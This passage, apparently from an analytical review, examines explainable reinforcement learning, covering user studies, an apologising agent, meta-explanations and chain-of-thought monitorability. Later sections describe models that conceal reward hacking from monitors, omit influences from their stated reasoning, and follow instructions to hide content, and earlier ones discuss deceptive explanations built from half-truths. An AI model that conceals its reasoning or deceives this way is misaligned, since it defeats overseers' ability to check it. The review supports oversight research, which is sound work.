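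After each move, the robot answered a question about it with one of two answers, chosen at random. For one move to the right, the answer was either that the move had "a Q-value of 0.621" or that it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated the answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). Some questions asked why the robot had made its move, and others asked why it had not made a different one. Cruz and colleagues call answers to the second kind of question "counterfactual", but they are contrastive explanations in the sense used here.

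| Average rating | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, all answers | 1.94 | 7.33 |
| Q-value, standalone | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, contrastive | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, all answers | 7.56 | 8.36 |
| Probability, standalone | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probability, contrastive | 7.88 | 8.15 |

The non-experts had rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10, and the experts had rated theirs at 8 to 10. The gap of more than five points among non-experts is far too large to be due to chance, but it is not very surprising. A bare Q-value means almost nothing to a non-expert, so nearly any sentence in plain English might have done better. A stronger baseline would have been "because the table is that way", or a comparison of objectives such as speed and safety.

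Cruz and colleagues tested whether the ratings of each answer differed from 5, the middle of the scale, assuming that random ratings would average 5. They did not test whether the two kinds of answer differed from each other, which is the question that matters. This hardly affects the result for non-experts, but it makes the one-point difference among the 22 experts much less secure.

The evidence that people prefer contrastive answers is even weaker. Each robot move came with only one type of question, so the contrastive and standalone answers differed in the situation they explained as well as in wording. Two of the four contrastive answers compared a good move with one that had a 0% chance of success, which made the good move easy to justify. Participants only watched the robots and did not work with them, and Cruz and colleagues say they did not measure trust.

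### Testing what people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that asking people to rate an explanation's usefulness is not enough, because they can like an explanation that doesn't help them do anything. They propose measuring people's behaviour. Researchers can ask someone debugging an agent to predict its next action, identify its goal, or say what change in the situation would make it act differently. When someone works alongside an agent, researchers can measure how well the pair completes a task and how often the two get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanation, which the 2022 trial lacked.

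They would keep ratings, because comparing them with performance can reveal people who feel they understand an agent but are wrong.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, and ratings did poorly. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred participants then tried to identify the agent's goal from an explanation, with a 25% chance of guessing right. They answered correctly 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in a similar earlier situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a map of the image features that influenced the agent.

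Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the descriptions of the next action, more confident participants were less accurate. The score of 7.56 from the 2022 trial therefore cannot be used as a measure of understanding.

Asking people to identify the robot's goal would not suit explanations based on probability of success, since "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table" states the goal. Asking them to predict the robot's next move would not work either if the explanation lists the odds of every move. It might be fairer to ask people to predict when the robot will fail, or to decide when to take over from it. Cruz and colleagues planned to follow the trial with questions that test comprehension.

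### An agent that apologises

The group's other working system connects an explanation to a change in behaviour. *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which the agent acts, then assesses whether the user has reacted badly and whether something it has just done could be the cause. If so, it apologises by acknowledging the harm, naming its cause and saying what it will do differently, and it changes its priorities to match.

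The agent uses multi-objective reinforcement learning. Before it meets a user, it learns several policies that make different trade-offs, and the apology only changes which of them it follows. It switches between them using a threshold for each objective, a level of performance that it tries to reach before it seeks more of anything else. To compare two actions, the agent caps each score at its threshold and compares the capped scores in a fixed order, starting with the main task. If the capped scores are all equal, it compares the full scores in the same order.

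In an invented example, an agent chooses between two actions that are scored on the main task and two kinds of harm. Action *a* scores (10, −5, 0) and action *b* scores (8, 0, −5). The threshold for the main task is 6, and the thresholds for the two harms are set so low that every action meets them. Both actions meet every threshold, so their capped scores are equal. The agent then compares the full scores and chooses *a*, because it scores 10 on the main task and *b* scores 8.

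Now the user objects to the first kind of harm, and the agent raises the second threshold to 0. The two actions still tie on the main task, but on the second objective *a* scores −5 and *b* scores 0, so the agent picks *b*. If the user also objects to the other harm and the third threshold rises to 0, the agent still picks *b*, because it compares the second objective before the third. If the main task's threshold had been 9, *b* would have fallen short of it and the agent would have picked *a* regardless of the user's objections.

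The reason stated in an apology of this kind matches something inside the agent. "I will give priority to the cat" describes a threshold that has moved, which can change what the agent does. In the terms of the Causal XRL Framework, the apology reports a change of disposition.

### The cat and the table

Harland and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated living room on a grid. The agent had to collect rubbish and bring it home, and it could cause harm by leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. It earned 50 points for finishing and lost 1 for every step and 50 for each harm. The researchers designed two layouts in which it could not finish without causing at least one harm. In the first layout, the easy route displaced the table but spared the cat, and in the second it did the reverse.

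They also simulated the user, who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither, and became upset exactly when the agent harmed something the user cared about. The agent always knew whether the user was upset. The experiment does not show how the agent would cope with a real person, who might be annoyed about something else or hide their annoyance. The apology was a template with the relevant harm filled in.

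The system worked best in the second layout with a user who objected only to disturbing the cat. From six of the eight starting combinations of thresholds, the agent went from always disturbing the cat to never disturbing it, and displaced the table instead.

In the first layout, the result was less satisfactory for a user who objected to the table being moved. When the agent initially prioritised the main task, the share of runs in which it left the table in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points, but the share in which it finished the task fell by 70 points. The agent had never learned the longer route that would have let it collect the rubbish without moving the table, so it could only switch to a policy that avoided the table by wandering or repeating a pointless move until time ran out. Harland and colleagues regard giving up the task as desirable when the harm is serious. This is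 reasonable, but moving a table is probably not a serious harm.

A user who minded both harms in the second layout received an apology in all 800 episodes. The agent correctly identified the problem 99% of the time but kept running over the cat's tail, so an accurate apology was no sign that its behaviour would change. To their credit, the designers wrote the template for repeated apologies to acknowledge that the agent cannot improve further.

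In the first layout, accuracy averaged 94% for the user who minded harm to the table, 40% for the one who minded both harms, and 9% for the one who minded harm to the cat. The 9% average somewhat understates the agent's accuracy, because it counts the four starting combinations that led to no apologies as zero. In the other four, accuracy was still poor, ranging from 8% to 29%.

### What followed the apologising agent

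The later paper *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea beyond apology. It proposes an agent that would read facial expressions or tone of voice, infer which objective the user cares about and switch policy, either at once or in small steps. The agent could also store preferences for several users. The paper contains no experiment. It warns that an agent which reviews its own conduct may hide problems, and it recommends explaining each update to the user. It adds that, because the agent corrects itself only after something has gone wrong, the user may be owed some repair as well as a change of policy.

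*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) surveys other researchers' studies from 2020 to 2023 and lists twelve components of an apology, including taking responsibility, explaining, offering repair and following through. By that standard the 2023 agent's apology is incomplete, since the agent promises to do better but does not put the table back. Harland and colleagues found few technical implementations to review. They published the journal version in December 2025. A page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also titled *AI Apology*, describes a doctoral project in which Harland is to build and evaluate a more advanced version of the agent.

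Other groups have since tested parts of the idea that could not be tested with the simulated user. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot apologies in a study of 162 people. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a routine or purely empathic one, although they sometimes favoured empathy when the error involved bias. This supports the decision to include an explanation in the apology, at least as far as user preferences are concerned.

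*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether large language models change their behaviour after apologising. Copies of four models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The researchers specified how the previous round had gone, let each copy decide whether to apologise, and recorded its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, then betrayed its partner even when the partner cooperated. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had betrayed a partner and offered compensation with their apology, mutual cooperation followed. In Harland's agent, the same step of the program produces both the apology and the change of priorities, but a language model can apologise without that change.

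## Do such explanations justify trust and help people oversee the agent?

Dazeley and colleagues expect that people who get deeper explanations of an agent's motives will form a more accurate picture of what it can do. That should lead them to accept and trust its decisions, and to judge better when to override it. The 2021 paper cites a study by Awad and colleagues of accidents in cars that a human and a machine control together. When the backup driver failed to step in, people blamed a machine less than they blamed a human, perhaps because they were unsure what the machine could do. In 2023, Dazeley and colleagues also expected that reinforcement learning agents would gain trust and social acceptance if they explained themselves as people do.

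Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. It is warranted only if the system is reliable in the current situation, so people should trust the system less when it is about to make a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good, and its supervisor accepts 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. She overrides 24 good recommendations and catches 6 bad ones. If a fluent explanation increases her trust so that she accepts 90% of both, she overrides only 8 good recommendations but catches only 2 bad ones. To improve her oversight, an explanation would have to make her accept more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones. The 2021 paper mostly treats trust as the goal, but it also suggests that explanations may help people know when to override a system, and that requires their trust to be warranted.

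### Satisfying and true explanations

Dazeley and colleagues raise the main difficulty themselves. If people cannot trust an agent's decision, why should they trust its explanation of that decision?

If a designer trains an agent to explain itself by rewarding explanations that users accept or say they understand, the agent will learn whichever explanation earns the most reward, whether or not it is true. Suppose users accept an accurate explanation 60% of the time and a more agreeable false one 90% of the time. At one point per acceptance, the false explanation earns 0.9 points on average and the accurate one 0.6. If the designer subtracts 2 points for each detected falsehood, the false explanation still earns more unless people detect at least 15% of falsehoods, since 0.9 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.6. Users who ask for an explanation don't know the agent's reason, so they are badly placed to detect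 a false explanation.

The group's own conversational design is open to this objection. Its agent aims to bring the explainee to quiescence, which the 2021 paper describes as the utility driving the conversation. The paper places the conversation at the fourth order of intentionality because the agent is trying to move the explainee towards acceptance. It places persuasive technology, which is designed to change people's beliefs or behaviour, at the same order. The three-stage cycle has no step for checking whether the agent has clarified its decision or only persuaded the explainee to accept it.

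Other explanations are meant to deceive. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of an agent that negotiates for a company and misleads a customer to get a better deal. They cite maxims by Sakama and colleagues for keeping dishonesty to a minimum: an agent should not lie if it can reach its objective with "bullshit", should not bullshit if withholding information is enough, and should do none of these if a half-truth will work. An explanation that followed the last maxim might contain no false statements, so a customer could not detect the deception by checking each sentence.

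An agent can also mislead people without anyone intending it, by leaving something out to keep the explanation short. This is a problem for the group's recommendation to give short explanations with few causes. "The car had the right of way" may be true, but it would mislead a passenger if the car had also failed to classify the object in front of it.

### The case for and against meta-explanation

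As a remedy, Dazeley and colleagues propose the meta-explanation, which reports how the agent arrived at its explanation. They would keep it disconnected from the agent's learning, memory and rewards, so that the agent could not learn to adjust it to win approval. They conclude that the meta-explanation would reflect the agent's behaviour accurately.

That conclusion is too strong. Separation removes one cause of distortion, but an account can be wrong without any incentive to please. The formula that Cruz and colleagues used to turn Q-values into chances of success includes no reward for satisfying anyone, yet it can badly understate a robot's chances. Whoever produces a meta-explanation also has to decide what to leave out when turning millions of numbers from a neural network into a readable account.

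Records the agent makes while deciding, together with experiments on the agent, would be more convincing evidence that its explanations are accurate. If a car's meta-explanation gives its prediction that a pedestrian would give way as the cause, engineers can change that prediction and see whether the car brakes. They would also need to test the account of how the agent selected its explanation, for example by checking whether the agent gives the same reason to a listener who is harder to please. Dazeley and colleagues say that people should be able to verify explanations, but don't set out a test of this kind.

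Meta-explanations seem better suited to specialists than to laypeople. Dazeley and Vamplew's group concede that they may be harder to understand than ordinary explanations, and place them outside the normal conversation, for people who want more detail. The 2021 paper mentions an IEEE working group that distinguishes five audiences for transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. Certifiers and investigators could examine a meta-explanation on a passenger's behalf. The passenger's trust would then depend on the examiners' competence and independence rather than on her own understanding, which is not how Dazeley and Vamplew's group set out to build trust.

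Dazeley and colleagues expect organisations that deploy deceptive agents to hide how those agents make decisions and generate explanations. Governments could compel disclosure, but the group suspect that some governments would be unwilling to reveal these details about their own systems. They also worry that companies will treat an ordinary explanation as enough to satisfy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

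Companies that build language models have disclosed only part of what outsiders would need for a similar purpose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Two concern whether the text is natural and whether it is faithful to the model's actual process. The other two concern how well a monitor detects misbehaviour and how much the reasoning helps it do so. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four.

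### Interpretable models as an alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are usually less accurate. On data about criminal reoffending, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used.

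Dazeley and colleagues partly accommodate this view. They say that for a purely reactive system, a direct interpretation of how it processed its input is both an explanation and a meta-explanation. When an agent decides by a short list of rules, the reason a person reads is the process that produced the decision, so the agent has no opportunity to choose a more pleasing reason.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to a car that steers from camera images, since nobody knows how to replace its whole perception system with a few readable rules. But designers can still make parts of the system interpretable. If the agent gives each route a separate safety value and rejects any route below a fixed minimum, people can read that decision rule even if a neural network supplies the values. This favours the group's work on multi-objective agents over their plans for conversational explanations. For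 bail decisions, where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, I see little reason to prefer the opaque model, even if it can generate such explanations.

### What explanations do for the people who receive them

The best evidence that combining explanations improves understanding comes from Anderson and colleagues' *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They divided 124 participants into four groups and tested how well they understood a game-playing agent's behaviour. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most influenced the agent. Another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

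Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (F = 8.369, p = 0.005). These figures imply that the difference between the two groups accounts for about 12% of the variation in their scores. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who did not. Saliency maps had a weaker effect, which accounts for about 2% of the variation and is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.0858).

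The evidence from these tests is stronger for explanations over no explanation than for Dazeley and colleagues' further claim that two explanations worked better than one. For example, Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of the bars by pooling participants who saw only the bars with those who saw both explanations, which does not show how much the second explanation added. The combination also demanded extra mental effort, which an operator with seconds to decide whether to take over may not be able to spare. The tests measured how well participants understood the agent, not whether they would have overridden it at the right moment.

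Dazeley and colleagues hope that conversation might spread the effort over several turns. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups and gave them all static explanations of image classifiers. One group could then question EMCEE, a system the researchers had trained to discuss such explanations. Another questioned the standard model EMCEE was based on, and the control group read written material instead. EMCEE improved understanding, acceptance and trust more than either alternative. Its users also became better at choosing the best of several AI models from the explanations alone, which is closer to a test of warranted trust than a rating is.

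Those participants judged the models at leisure and did not have to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. Some of the answers they received were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues filtered false statements out of EMCEE's training data with a detector that was right on 79.5% of test sentences. Annotators found EMCEE's answers more accurate than the standard model's, but a user without expertise would still have had trouble spotting the remaining errors.

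*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. Participants who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But participants in both conditions relied on the system too much, following its advice when they should have rejected it, and conversations powered by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suggest that explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. Understanding and trust increased together, as Dazeley and Vamplew's group predicted, but the study is serious evidence against the last step in the group's argument, because these gains didn't give people the judgement to know when to override the system.

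Neither conversational study tested the levels themselves. In 2023 Dazeley and colleagues knew of no attempt to build the full Causal XRL Framework. They considered a 2018 system by Neerincx and colleagues the most advanced implementation of explanations at several levels, but that system predates their levels and covers only the lower two. Later researchers have often defined their own levels. Starting with a cultural explanation and working down might therefore still reduce over-reliance, but it might also increase it, because an explanation like "I had the right of way and thought you would expect me to continue" makes a car sound much more perceptive than it may be.

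### Language models that state their own reasons

Dazeley and colleagues developed their levels with agents such as cars and robots in mind, and did not apply them to language models. Their distinction between satisfying and true explanations is still relevant to language-model agents, which can produce a fluent reason for almost anything they do.

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine David, who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant answers that he had mentioned travelling with a child and preferring the outdoors. David is satisfied and asks nothing further, a state the 2021 paper calls quiescence. But he can't tell whether his remarks shaped the recommendation or the assistant only used them to justify it afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that such a fluent, personal answer may encourage him to trust the assistant too much.

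Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text does not meet the group's condition of separation from learning, although it looks like a promising source of meta-explanations because the model produces it while working on the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain of thought as a learned representation whose contents depend on training pressures, and warns against mistaking it for a complete account of the model's computation.

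Experiments have found that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises studies in which hints added to a question changed models' answers, but the models did not always acknowledge the hints in their reasoning. The same paper cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training models against a monitor that read their reasoning encouraged them to conceal reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend). Dazeley and colleagues feared something similar in 2021. When training rewards an explanation for the impression it makes on a reader, the model can learn to hide its misconduct while continuing it.

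Written reasoning can be unreliable for monitoring even when the model needs it to reach the answer, and so cannot have added it afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures at three different levels of necessity, found by intervening on the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. A chain of thought can evidently contain steps the model needs and still omit something a monitor needs to know.

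Brevity also limits oversight, though less than the group's warning about omission might suggest. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason in fewer words. Their shorter reasoning was mostly less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, but it revealed about as often when a biasing factor had influenced an answer. Where it revealed this influence less often, the decline depended on how much the training had compressed the original reasoning, not on its final length.

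In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated. Models can now work out more without writing it down, so their written reasoning has to contain less. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

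AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The result shows what models can conceal when instructed, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, using both as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In March 2026, OpenAI had been more optimistic.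 It had found that models were poor at controlling their reasoning and became worse at it with more post-training, the stage that usually includes reinforcement learning, but the later results suggest this may not last.

Written reasoning still helps with oversight, even if it is an incomplete account. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had recommended using such monitoring alongside other safety methods because it might prove fragile. Monitoring is a more modest use of explanations than Dazeley and colleagues had in mind. A monitor can treat a stated reason as a clue and check it against the agent's actions, whereas a passenger who asks her car for an explanation usually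 has to accept the answer.

There is also partial support for their proposal to keep some explanations away from the agent's rewards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that makes a model's reasoning more informative without using feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, including some degraded by direct pressure from a monitor. In models they had not degraded, it improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The support is partial because the method keeps the explanation's audience from deciding the reward but still trains the explanation, which Dazeley and colleagues wanted to avoid for meta-explanations.
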